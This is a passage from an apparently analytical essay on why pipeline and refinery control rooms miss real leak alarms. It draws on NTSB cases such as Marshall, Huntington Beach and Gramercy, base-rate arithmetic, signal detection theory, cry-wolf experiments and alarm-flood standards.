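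From about 12:20 to 2:20 a.m., the night controller and the pipeline superintendent on shore compared the flow meters at the two ends by hand and found that 16 to 20 barrels an hour were going missing. Beta intended this manual method for times when communications had failed, and set the threshold for a leak at a gap of 5 percent over an hour. On any line moving more than 400 barrels an hour, a loss of 20 barrels would fall below that threshold. But the staff were now using the method alongside the software, which had already indicated seven times that oil was missing, and this separate calculation also showed a loss.

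They did stop the pump and call out a boat. Its crew followed the pipeline in the dark with a spotlight and flashlights, and tried to smell oil on the water. The crew reported finding nothing at 5:10 a.m., and at 5:11 the night controller restarted the pump. The same boat went back after sunrise and found a sheen 60 feet wide and a mile and a half long.

Other people had seen the oil long before. At 6:13 p.m., about two hours after the first alarm, the crew of a passing vessel saw a sheen and soon reported it to the Coast Guard and the National Response Center, which takes reports of spills. At 6:58 a satellite detected what looked like oil less than three miles from the pipeline. The authorities decided they could not send anyone until morning, partly because their crews were supporting an air show. Nobody passed either report to Beta, and no rule required them to.

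Beta's written procedure told controllers, in bold red letters, to shut down the pipeline if they suspected a leak or the leak detection system indicated one. They were then to isolate the line by closing valves at three places. The system indicated a leak at 4:10 in the afternoon, so the procedure required a shutdown even if the controllers doubted the alarm. They stopped the pump eight times that night but did not isolate the line after any of the first seven stops.

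PHMSA estimated that about 34 barrels had leaked by five minutes after the first alarm. The spill eventually reached about 588 barrels and caused an estimated $160 million in damage. The 34 barrels probably include some oil lost before the alarm, because a leak of 34 barrels every five minutes would have passed 588 in under an hour and a half. A prompt response could not have prevented the loss of all the other 554 barrels, since oil can drain from a pipe after the valves close. The NTSB says only that shutting down and isolating the line would have reduced the spill significantly, which seems right.

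### A leak with no alarm

The Main Pass Oil Gathering pipeline, off Louisiana, suggests that a control room can perform just as poorly without the false alarms and misleading location that caused trouble at Huntington Beach. On the evening of 15 November 2023, a fitting on this underwater line lost its seal after the seabed moved. About 1.1 million gallons of crude oil escaped into the Gulf, more than at Marshall and more than 40 times as much as at Huntington Beach.

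According to the NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, the SCADA system indicated a leak for more than 11 hours without alerting anyone. The controller was unsure whether the data was accurate and did not shut the pipeline down. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025) puts the delay at nearly 13 hours from when the gauges first showed a possible problem. The two figures may use different start or end times.

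The Main Pass controller had to notice that something was wrong as well as interpret it, while alarms alerted the Huntington Beach controllers eight times. Both control rooms took about half a day to stop their pipelines for good, and in both the staff doubted the instruments. Since the Main Pass accident, the pipeline's owner, Third Coast, has reported adding a leak detection alarm with a tolerance based on past flows, along with new procedures and training on leaks. The alarm should help, but controllers may still distrust the data behind it, and that distrust was enough to make eight alarms ineffective at Huntington Beach.

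PHMSA responded to the accident in January 2026 by proposing a $9.6 million penalty against the pipeline's operating company for alleged safety violations. It was the largest penalty the regulator had ever proposed in a pipeline case (S&P Global, 2026).

### When controllers stopped quickly

Detailed accounts of successes are harder to find. The 2012 study counts 59 pipelines that were shut down within 40 minutes but doesn't describe who decided what. A short account does exist of one partial success, the response to a spill into the Yellowstone River near Laurel, Montana, on the night of 1 July 2011.

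When a 12-inch crude oil pipeline failed at about 10:40 p.m., the controllers shut down the pumps and the valves at the start of the line within ten minutes of receiving alarms, the National Academies report. They seem to have acted on the alarms alone, before they had worked out the cause. The control room staff and their supervisor then studied the SCADA data for another 46 minutes, while oil drained into the river, before they closed a remotely controlled valve just upstream. About 1,510 barrels (roughly 63,000 gallons) escaped.

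In the first ten minutes, the Yellowstone staff responded as Enbridge's ten-minute rule intended, stopping the pumps before they tried to work out what was wrong. At Huntington Beach, the controllers let a pump run for an hour after the first alarm while they considered the problem, and at Marshall the staff started the pumps to find out what was wrong. Stopping first did not help the Yellowstone staff diagnose the problem any faster, but it reduced the harm from the delay.

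Marshall ended with a quick shutdown once the gas company called. The equipment and most of the organization were the same as during the previous 17 hours. The difference was that nobody could now explain the evidence as a software fault.

Some quick shutdowns need no human judgement. The NTSB notes that on the San Pedro Bay line, abnormally low pressure would automatically stop every pump in less than five seconds. The designers left controllers to judge only the smaller, more ambiguous leaks. That is sensible, but it means controllers get the cases where mistakes are easiest to make.

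### Four differences between the cases

Controllers may be more likely to catch a leak when they have a signal independent of the instruments in doubt, a clear trigger for stopping the pipeline, the authority to stop it, and practice with rare events. Some of these factors explain the cases better than others.

**An independent signal** is the best-supported difference between catches and misses. At Marshall and Huntington Beach, staff kept doubting the leak despite repeated readings from the same system, but accepted it as soon as somebody saw oil. However, people can easily overestimate how independent a check is. The field operator at Platform Elly used his own eyes, but the software had told him where to look. The manual flow calculation bypassed the software but still relied on flow meters. The boat crew's check had neither weakness, but on their first trip they had to find a film of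 oil on the water at night.

Shaw and colleagues call it a basic engineering principle that a pipeline should have at least two leak detection methods that rely on entirely different physics. A sensor outside the pipe that detects escaped oil, for example, would not share the errors of a flow meter inside it. But companies mostly rely on pressure and flow readings because they already have the equipment. In practice, the second method is often a phone call from a member of the public. This worked 45 times in the 2012 figures, but it depends on the call reaching the control room.

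**A clear trigger** was not enough at Huntington Beach, where the instruction was very clear, or at Marshall, where staff had a list of leak triggers and a time limit. In both cases, staff first explained the alarm and then applied the rule to their explanation. A trigger helps only when people act on the indication itself, as the Yellowstone controllers apparently did when they stopped their pumps. At Main Pass, the controller had no alarm to act on.

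Restarting was often the more dangerous decision. Huntington Beach's controllers were willing to stop the pipeline, sometimes within a minute of the alarm, but they had no set condition to meet before restarting it. They started it again after leaving it shut down for an hour, rebooting a computer, or hearing that a boat had found nothing in the dark. At Marshall, too, most of the oil was lost during the two startups. Shaw and colleagues, who studied a larger set of cases, found that in several of the bigger releases, procedures seemed to have let controllers ignore alarms or restart pumps. A rule about when to stop is inadequate if it lets controllers decide for themselves that they have stopped for long enough.

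**Authority to stop** explains less than one might expect. The Huntington Beach controllers used theirs repeatedly, and the Marshall controller had it too. In its summary of Main Pass, the NTSB blames the controller's uncertainty and doesn't mention a need for permission. An unsure person with full authority will often do nothing or consult others. The slow part of the response at Laurel involved a supervisor and a group discussion.

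Controllers also need a means of using their authority. A natural gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in September 2010 and killed eight people. The National Academies recount that the operator, Pacific Gas and Electric, took 95 minutes to stop the gas because qualified staff had to reach two valves and close them by hand. A company manager later acknowledged that remotely controlled valves could have saved about an hour. They would not have saved the other half hour or so, during which people still had to understand what had happened and give the order.

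**Practice with rare events** was missing wherever investigators looked for it. Beta was supposed to rehearse an emergency shutdown of the line every year, but it could not produce a record of any rehearsal in the previous five years. Its controllers had no formal training in how to understand the leak detection system. The company said its course on the system was for people who maintained the software, but the controllers also needed training because they had to interpret the system. The NTSB concluded that insufficient training contributed to the 14-hour delay.

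The NTSB's survey for its 2005 study had already found that only 23 of 91 control centres had a simulator. Training coordinators said that their trainees struggled most with leak detection tools and trend screens, and that simulators were invaluable because a trainee might never see a real leak on the job. The NTSB recommended that PHMSA require leak simulations, on a computer or otherwise, and PHMSA changed its rules. Beta was operating under those rules in 2021, and PHMSA found that Beta had not given its controllers the training they needed.

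Still, the case for practice rests on trainers' opinions and on the lack of training found after accidents. Many control rooms with equally poor training may have handled their leaks well. Showing that practice makes the difference would require knowing how much the controllers who made the quick shutdowns had practiced, and the national figures do not include that.

### Why these cases cannot give a catch rate

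The same difficulty affects the whole comparison. Suppose that 200 pipelines rupture, and controllers shut down 190 of them within ten minutes while the other ten keep pumping all night and become major spills. Investigators will write long reports on most of those ten and on few of the rest, so their files will be full of controllers who explained away alarms, even though controllers caught 95 percent of the ruptures. The files would look much the same if controllers had caught half. The 2005 finding that SCADA made matters worse in ten of 13 accidents therefore applies only to accidents bad enough to investigate, and we cannot use it to estimate how often SCADA or its users fail.

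PHMSA's incident reports avoid part of this problem, because companies have to report small spills and well-handled ones too. But they can still mislead. The National Academies found that hazardous liquid spills were 1.5 to 3 times larger where the valves were remotely controlled than where they were manual, even though remote valves are faster. This is probably because companies fit them to larger pipelines, which have more oil to lose. Comparing control rooms with and without a leak alarm, or with and without a simulator, could mislead for a similar reason.

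Reports of real spills also leave out false alarms. A control room that shut down the pipeline at every small change in a gauge reading would have an excellent hit rate but move very little oil. To measure both missed leaks and false alarms, a company would have to count the alarms its controllers rightly dismissed and simulate leaks during ordinary shifts without warning the controllers.

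## Why do trained people dismiss correct alarms?

Most leak alarms are false, even when the software is good, because leaks are rare. A controller who dismisses an alarm is usually right, and can be right for years before a real leak occurs. Accident files leave out those correct dismissals, which makes the mistaken one look stranger than it was.

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

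Take an illustrative pipeline that has a leak in 1 of every 10,000 checking periods. The software detects 99 percent of leaks and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the periods without one. Over a million periods it would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No leak | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are true, or just under 1 percent. The software has the same error rate in both rows, but it has nearly 10,000 times as many chances to err in the second. The same arithmetic applies to an AI monitor that looks for rare misbehaviour.

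Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert quoted in InsideClimate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, also put the share of false leak alarms at 99 in 100. His figure was an estimate from experience, but real leaks are certainly rare. Borener and Patterson's *Remote Control Spill Reduction Technology*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, calculated a rate of 0.000506 pipe leaks per mile per year from company reports for 1988 to 1994. At that rate, a line as long as Enbridge's Line 6B would have a leak about every seven years. If we count each leak as one period, the illustrative figure of 1 in 10,000 fits a check every six hours. With hourly checks and the same error rates, only about one alarm in 600 would be true.

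Suppose the controller gets a second, independent indication, which appears in 95 percent of leaks and in 2 percent of periods without one. It would accompany about 94 of the 99 true alarms and 200 of the 9,999 false ones. When both signals are present, the chance of a leak is 94 in 294, or about 32 percent. The second indication alone would be right less than once in 200 times, so each signal is weak evidence without the other.

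This works only if the two systems' false alarms have different causes. If one stuck flow meter sets off both, the chance stays near 1 percent. InsideClimate News counted 16 high-priority alarms at Marshall, but many relied on the same pressure readings, so they were not 16 separate pieces of evidence.

### When it pays to stop

Suppose that missing a leak costs as much as 500 shutdowns. If the chance of a leak is *p*, keeping the pipeline running has an expected cost of 500 × *p* shutdowns, and stopping costs one. Stopping therefore has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is above 1/500, or 0.2 percent. After a single alarm in the example, the chance of a leak is about 1 percent, five times that threshold.

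Over the million periods, three policies would compare like this:

| Policy | Shutdowns | Missed leaks | Total cost, in shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every alarm | 0 | 100 | 50,000 |
| Stop at every alarm | 10,098 | 1 | 10,598 |
| Stop only if the independent check agrees | 294 | About 6 | About 3,270 |

A controller who dismisses every alarm is right 99 percent of the time, but this is by far the most expensive policy. The best policy is to run the independent check, because if it finds nothing, the chance of a leak falls to about 0.05 percent and it is reasonable to keep pumping. But the table assumes the check is instant. At Marshall and Huntington Beach, checking took most of a night, and when it takes that long, it is better to stop the pumps first.

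The ratio of 500 is made up. For scale, the NTSB put the cleanup at Marshall at more than $767 million by July 2012, so the ratio there would be 500 if a shutdown cost about $1.5 million. Most leaks are far smaller, so a company would need its own figures. Ugarov et al. (2026) note in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* that the best threshold for a warning depends on how much its users mind false alarms and missed events, and that the only guidance so far has been to treat the two as equally bad. If they were, stopping would be worthwhile only when the chance of a leak was above 50 percent, and a controller should keep pumping even with both indications showing.

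Experience does little to correct a controller who dismisses too many alarms. Someone who dismissed 50 alarms in a row on the illustrative pipeline would have about a 60 percent chance of being right every time, and would have good reason to trust their judgement. Yet each dismissal would still have had an expected cost nearly five times that of a shutdown.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well a detector can tell leaks from normal operation, its sensitivity, from how much evidence it requires before it raises an alarm, its response threshold. Imagine the imbalance readings as two overlapping bell curves, one for periods with a leak and one for periods without. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is a line drawn across the curves, and any reading above the line sets off the alarm.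 Both can be worked out from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. When *c* is zero, the threshold lies midway between the peaks. A lower threshold makes *c* negative and increases both hits and false alarms.

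The illustrative detector is excellent, with a *d′* of about 4.65, yet 99 percent of its alarms are false. Raising the threshold until only 1 in 10,000 periods without a leak sets off an alarm would make about 45 percent of its alarms true, but the detector would miss 17 or 18 of every 100 leaks. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often give warnings that are mostly false. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) say that designers tend to set the threshold low anyway because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

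In leak detection, the threshold also affects how long an alarm takes. In a simple model by Borener and Patterson, the software raises an alarm when the missing volume reaches a threshold *Q*, so a leak of rate *r* triggers it after time *Q*/*r*. Random measurement noise adds up like a small leak of rate *w* and sets off false alarms at a rate of *w*/*Q*. On Line 6B, a leak of a tenth of the flow would lose about 830 gallons a minute and trigger an alarm after five minutes if the threshold were 4,150 gallons. Doubling the threshold would halve the false alarms from noise but delay the alarm to ten minutes.

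In this model, raising the threshold does not reduce false alarms that have a specific cause, such as a valve that somebody opened without reporting it. Reducing those takes better information. The closed valves at Niles, which nobody had entered in Enbridge's software, caused this kind of problem.

Controllers also have a sensitivity and a threshold. When they respond to fewer alarms after a run of false ones, they have raised their threshold, so they order fewer needless shutdowns but also act on fewer correct alarms. Checking the pressure history improves their sensitivity, which can reduce both kinds of error.

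### What people do when alarms are often false

People respond less to alarms after many false ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) had 138 students work on computer tasks while alarms went off, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern known as probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none.

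Probability matching, which means responding to alarms at the same rate as they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true, responding to a random 75 percent of them is correct 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while responding to all of them is correct 75 percent of the time.

The most useful experiments for control rooms are in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). Students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system judged the quality of each container. The system caught 80 percent of bad containers and raised false alarms for 40 percent of good ones, a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.1. The researchers varied how common bad containers were across five groups, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of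 alarms were true. Students practised with feedback and then saw the system's actual error rates.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. The group in which 10 percent of alarms were true eventually responded to only about 16 percent of them. Across the three groups in which half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90 percent of them. Another 16 responded to some and not others. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as a compromise by people reluctant to ignore alarms altogether.

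The second experiment, with 80 students, added a check that took about eight seconds and was always correct. The cry-wolf effect nearly vanished. Students checked most alarms even when 90 percent were false, and in the 10 percent group they made the right decision about 98 percent of the time. Although both kinds of error affected their payment equally, many students accepted a 10 percent risk of a false alarm without checking, but almost none accepted a 10 percent risk of a miss. Checking took time from their other work. In the groups with the least reliable alarms, students placed about 61 supply orders when they could check and about 75 when they could not.

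A third experiment raised the checking time to about 14 seconds, but still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. In a fourth experiment, extra work changed how people responded, so being busy probably affects people's willingness to check more than a few seconds' effort does.

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means staying passive when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, while misses should mainly reduce reliance. The first experiment supports this, because every student relied on the alarm's silence when it was nearly always correct, regardless of how many false alarms they had experienced. However, Manzey and colleagues also cite studies in which false alarms reduced both, so the two effects may not be fully separate.

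At Marshall, the control room failed to comply with the leak alarms, and the regional manager wrongly relied on the absence of phone calls as evidence that there was no leak.

### Why air traffic controllers did not cry wolf

Studies of air traffic control found much less of the effect. Controllers' screens warn them when two aircraft are about to come too close or one is flying too low. After several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly, the US Federal Aviation Administration asked for a study of how they used these alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined recordings of 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings from 22 facilities.

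Air traffic controllers gave no response to 62 percent of the conflict alerts at centres that handle cruising aircraft, and to 44 percent at those that handle traffic near airports. None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error. When controllers acted on a conflict, they acted before the alert 67 percent of the time. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. They warn that so many unhelpful alerts could make people less responsive, but every ignored alert in the sample was harmless, so the data cannot show how often controllers ignore a real one.

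*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested more directly whether controllers learn to ignore alerts when many are false. Radar tracks of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities showed that 47 percent were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones, and no less likely to respond. They also often acted before the alert. With only five facilities to compare, the study could have missed a modest effect.

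Air traffic controllers can see the aircraft, which best explains why these results differ from those of the first experiments. Controllers watch the same tracks all day and often know about a conflict before the software warns them, so their response does not depend much on whether they trust the alert. Trust also mattered less to how Manzey's students responded once they could check an alarm for themselves.

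The alerts were also true more often than leak alarms are. If 47 percent were false, 53 percent were true. In the laboratory, Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39 percent of warnings were true, and slowly when only 25 percent were. Neither field study shows how people behave when 1 percent of alarms are true.

Pipeline controllers are somewhere in between. They can check alarms against the raw readings, but no reading shows them the oil the way radar shows an aircraft, and a startup and a leak can look alike. The students' check took seconds and was never wrong, while the check at Marshall was a phone call to an analyst whose software did not work properly under the conditions he was diagnosing. Operator B1 also had three other lines to run.

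### The wrong comparison at Marshall

The control room staff in the Marshall spill judged the alarms by their experience of other alarms. The NTSB calls it "natural" that they assumed column separation, since ruptures were so rare and leak alarms so common at startups and shutdowns. But that experience came from all the lines the control room ran, and Line 6B was not typical of them.

In 2010 the analysts averaged between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about leak alarms per shift. MBS analyst B told investigators that in a typical shift, three in five calls were due to column separation. At two shifts a day, that is roughly 700 to 1,800 column separation calls a year across the control room. Line 6B accounted for only three such calls in the year before the accident, and none before July 2009, when Enbridge restricted the line's pressure.

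An alarm is stronger evidence of a leak on a line that seldom has false alarms, provided that leaks are about as common there as elsewhere. If Line 6B had three false alarms a year and one leak about every seven years, which is the national rate, software that caught every leak would make roughly 5 percent of its alarms real. If the software caught only one leak in five, close to the share in the 2012 leak detection study, the figure would be roughly 1 percent. Both estimates are well above the illustrative stopping threshold of 0.2 percent, and neither includes the evidence from the pressure at Marshall falling to zero.

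The staff did have some reason for their choice. Three alarms are too few to give a reliable rate, and the alarms on 25 and 26 July came during a shutdown and two startups, when false alarms are most likely. A better comparison would have been earlier startups of Line 6B, including those that set off no alarm. Operator C1 made roughly this comparison when he recalled his earlier startups without the Niles station.

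Any comparison with past cases should also have included the March 1991 rupture of another Enbridge pipeline, Line 3, at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, which spilled 1.7 million gallons. The Edmonton control room attributed the alarms to column separation and instrument error, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. Under an industry standard that the NTSB quotes, staff may use past causes as a guide to new alarms but should assess each alarm individually.

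### How the explanation survived the evidence

The wrong comparison can explain why staff accepted column separation within minutes of the rupture, but not why they still believed in it the next morning, after hours of further evidence. A likely reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs.

Evidence supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Column separation (a vapour bubble in the pipe) and a broken pipe would both be expected to cause low pressure, so low pressure by itself should have left the odds roughly unchanged. The staff counted it in favour of column separation because it fitted that explanation. Collecting more evidence of this kind would not have helped them tell which had happened.

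But they did once use their explanation to make a prediction. During the first startup, shift lead B1 estimated that about 20 minutes of pumping would fill the line and rejoin the oil columns. When the pressure had not recovered after that time, the analyst concluded that the column separation was severe. It might have been, and the estimate was rough. But suppose that a real column separation would overrun such an estimate one time in ten, and a rupture would do so every time. The overrun would then have raised a 1 percent chance of a leak to about 9 percent.

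The estimate came from the draft procedure the staff had borrowed, which was for starting a line with a *known* column separation. According to operator B2, they had used it once before, on a pipeline deliberately drained into storage tanks, so they knew why the pipe was not full. On Line 6B, they used it to calculate how long the bubble should last without first establishing that there was one.

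The staff also seem to have applied different standards to evidence for and against the alarms. The software fault over Niles had made the alarms less credible during the first startup. The analyst had corrected it by the second startup, and the alarms came back. They now deserved more weight, but the staff gave the same explanation for them as before.

Confirmation bias can't be the whole explanation, because several of the staff did consider a leak, and an expert told them it wasn't one. Bias is also easy to diagnose afterwards. If the line had been short of oil, the same persistence with the pumps would have looked like competent work, as it presumably had on many earlier shifts.

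The staff acted on another explanation for the alarm without first testing for a leak. The NTSB found that the operator, the shift lead and the supervisor had not looked for alternatives.

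## What happens when alarms arrive faster than a person can judge them?

The staff at Marshall and Huntington Beach had all night to think about their alarms. In other accidents, the alarm that mattered arrived among many others, and control room staff had seconds to judge it. An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than a person can assess them.

### How a backlog builds up

Suppose a controller needs two minutes to judge an alarm, and twelve alarms arrive at even intervals over ten minutes. The controller can deal with five of them in that time:

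alarms waiting = alarms arrived − (minutes passed ÷ minutes per alarm) = 12 − (10 ÷ 2) = 7

The seven remaining alarms take another 14 minutes to judge, even if no more arrive. If the twelfth is a leak alarm and the controller takes them in order, it waits 12 minutes, longer than the ten minutes Enbridge allowed for ruling out a leak. The same arithmetic applies to a queue of approval prompts from AI agents.

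Few people work through a queue of alarms in order. They skim the messages or clear a batch at once, so some alarms never get a proper look.

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a group of process safety specialists, defines a flood as beginning when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The controller in the example can keep up with at most five alarms in ten minutes, so old alarms can still be waiting when the flood is over by this definition.

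The Safety Centre took its definitions from two documents that control rooms in many industries use. The first is the International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), which is still the current edition. The second is EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has replaced the one the Safety Centre used. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) lists a new structure, updated terms and material on remote sites, but mentions no new limits. The association's online glossary defines a flood as more alarms than one operator can physically address, and gives no number.

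Pipelines have their own guide, the American Petroleum Institute's *Pipeline SCADA Alarm Management* (2016), known as RP 1167. *Control Room Management* (Maynard, 2012) reproduced the targets from an earlier edition. About 150 alarms a day for each controller, or one every ten minutes, were "very likely to be acceptable", and about 300, or two every ten minutes, were the most a controller could manage. These are averages for ordinary operation, so a control room could meet them over a day and still have a flood of alarms at the worst moment.

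### Fifteen seconds at Gramercy

On the evening of 23 May 1996, a controller in Findlay, Ohio, was operating a 68-mile Marathon pipeline in Louisiana, from a refinery at Garyville to a station at Zachary. He had just finished sending a batch of gasoline and started one of diesel. At about 10:00 p.m. the pipe split near Gramercy, where a digging machine had apparently damaged it the year before.

The NTSB's *Pipeline Accident Brief* (1998) says that SCADA reported high pressure at a Garyville pump at 10:01:53 and, almost immediately, that pumps there had shut down automatically because their inlet pressure was too low. The brief puts the line balance alarm, which signals that the meters at the two ends disagree, at 10:02:30. According to the NTSB's 2005 letter to the pipeline regulator, that alarm came 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another.

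The controller was expecting a line balance alarm, because liquid can keep coming out of the far end of a line for a while after the pumps at the start stop. Marathon's system showed that difference as a positive number, but this alarm showed a negative one because more gasoline was going into the pipe than coming out. He did not read far enough into the message to notice. He had acknowledged the first alarms one by one, then decided they all had the same cause and acknowledged the rest together without reading them.

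The controller suspected that a barge was the cause. The refinery sometimes loaded barges from the pipeline, which could lower the pressure enough to stop the pumps, and this had happened a few days earlier. He called the station operator at Garyville, who found that the refinery was loading a barge. Refinery staff said the volume was too small to have set off the alarms, but the two men blamed the barge anyway. About ten minutes after the first alarm, the controller restarted the pumps, and they shut down again.

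At 11:00:30 he received another line balance alarm, this time on its own. He read it closely, checked the flow meters at Zachary, concluded that the pipeline was leaking and began the emergency response at once. Crews closed the valves on either side of the break at about 2:30 a.m. The pipe released about 475,000 gallons of gasoline.

The NTSB's letter says that the second alarm's isolation allowed the controller to detect it and react. That is plausible, since the same person was reading the same kind of message on the same screen. But an hour had also passed, so the pump shutdown could no longer easily explain the alarm. Lack of time was not the only problem at 10:02 either. The barge explanation persisted well beyond a four-second gap, through a phone call, a contrary report from the refinery and a failed restart.

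The NTSB does not say how many alarms he received in those first ten minutes, so the Gramercy alarms may not count as a flood under the usual definition. But a handful within a minute was too many for him to judge, and a company that checks only its ten-minute totals could easily overlook such a burst.

### The flood at Milford Haven

The best documented alarm flood happened at an oil refinery in Wales, not on a pipeline. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, and an explosion followed about five hours later. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), summarizes the causes in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel that it could not leave.

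According to HSE's 1997 investigation report, 275 alarms went off in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds on average. The two operators had just under five seconds for each alarm if they shared them equally.

Most of the refinery's 2,040 alarms appeared as "high" priority, although many only provided information, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Nothing set the safety-critical alarms apart, and the operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion.

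The number of alarms was only one of the causes HSE lists. Others include poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and screens that gave no overview of the process. Staff had also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, much as the Marshall staff did with their pumps. With better alarms, the operators might have seen the problem sooner, but someone would still have had to stop the plant.

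HSE recommended that refineries make safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish and limit the number of alarms to what an operator can monitor. It also advised that plant safety should not ultimately depend on someone responding to an alarm. An automatic shutdown, like the one for very low pressure on the San Pedro Bay pipeline, meets that condition.

### What the limits rest on

The usual limits on alarm rates began as practical judgements. Bransby and Jenkinson surveyed alarm systems in chemical and power plants for HSE in *Alarming performance* (1998), which became the main basis for EEMUA 191 a year later. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering explains the limit of one alarm per ten minutes by the work each alarm requires. The operator has to notice it, investigate, choose an action, carry it out and check whether it worked, all without neglecting other duties. This is a sensible estimate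 of workload, but it does not measure how many more mistakes people make at two alarms per ten minutes, or at twelve.

Control rooms often exceed the limits. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a study of 37 operator consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, and an HSE study that found five.

The Center for Operator Performance, a research consortium of plant operators and equipment vendors, funded two experiments at Louisiana State University to find out whether the limits were right. Both used simulated liquid pipelines.

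The first study, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010), tested 39 student volunteers in ten scenarios each. They faced 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes, once listed by time and once grouped by priority. Response times were similar up to ten alarms and considerably longer at 20. Grouping helped, especially at the highest rate. A published version under the same title recommends no more than one alarm a minute, which matches the usual flood threshold. But the experiment did not test rates between 10 and 20 alarms, so performance could have begun to decline anywhere in that range.

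In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour sessions, at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Their response times differed significantly at 25 and 30. Chemical Processing reports that they took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where alarms began to queue. At 26 seconds each, a person can handle about 23 alarms in ten minutes, so 30 alarms would leave about seven waiting. At Milford Haven's rate, two operators working at this speed would have needed about an hour to handle 11 minutes of alarms.

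The operators kept up with the urgent alarms by spending less time on the rest. They could do this partly because only 5 percent of their alarms were high priority, whereas the students had equal numbers of high, medium and low ones. When the operators repeated part of the student experiment, they were about twice as fast as the students at 20 alarms per ten minutes but no faster at 10. Experience therefore helped mainly when alarms came quickly, and a company could not have seen the difference by watching its staff when alarms were infrequent.

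Chemical Processing's article, by one of the university's researchers and an engineer at the consortium, concludes that the industry limits are conservative. That may be true for simple alarms. But the operators had no other duties during the experiment, and an average of 20-odd seconds suggests that most of the alarms had a fairly obvious response. Ruling out a leak means comparing flows and reviewing the pressure history. If one of the alarms in a ten-minute period takes ten minutes to check, the controller has no time for the others, even though the rate is within every guide's target.

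### Removing, ranking and grouping alarms

Most alarm clean-ups begin by removing alarms. In the guides, an alarm signals a problem that requires someone to act, so a message that only reports normal operation belongs in a log. Engineers then look for what the IChemE Safety Centre calls "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. A common type is the chattering alarm, which switches on and off because a reading hovers around its limit. A short delay can fix it, or a deadband that keeps the alarm on until the reading has moved some way back from the limit. A few such alarms can make up much of the total. If engineers removed six of the twelve alarms in the earlier example, only one would be waiting after ten minutes.

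The Safety Centre suggests testing a proposed change on the past month's or year's alarms to see how many would have remained. A careful company would also include any real leaks in the test and check that their alarms would still have sounded.

After Gramercy, the NTSB asked Marathon to reconsider how it presented critical alarms. The company reviewed its leak alarms and cut them from 150–200 a day to 60, which is still about 22,000 a year. Real leaks are so rare that nearly all of those alarms must have been false. The NTSB doesn't say whether Marathon made the reduction with better data or just by raising the threshold, which would also have delayed alarms for real leaks.

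**Ranking** determines which alarm a controller handles first. The guides suggest giving about 80 percent of alarms low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. The NTSB's letter describes one oil company's ranking. The lowest level covered notices of normal operation, and the middle covered equipment in trouble. The top level, which included possible loss of product, required the controller to act and record the action. In the example of twelve alarms, a top-ranked leak alarm would wait two minutes at most, until the controller finished with the current one. The total backlog would stay the same, but the delay would shift to less important alarms. More than a quarter of the companies in the NTSB's 2005 survey did not rank their alarms.

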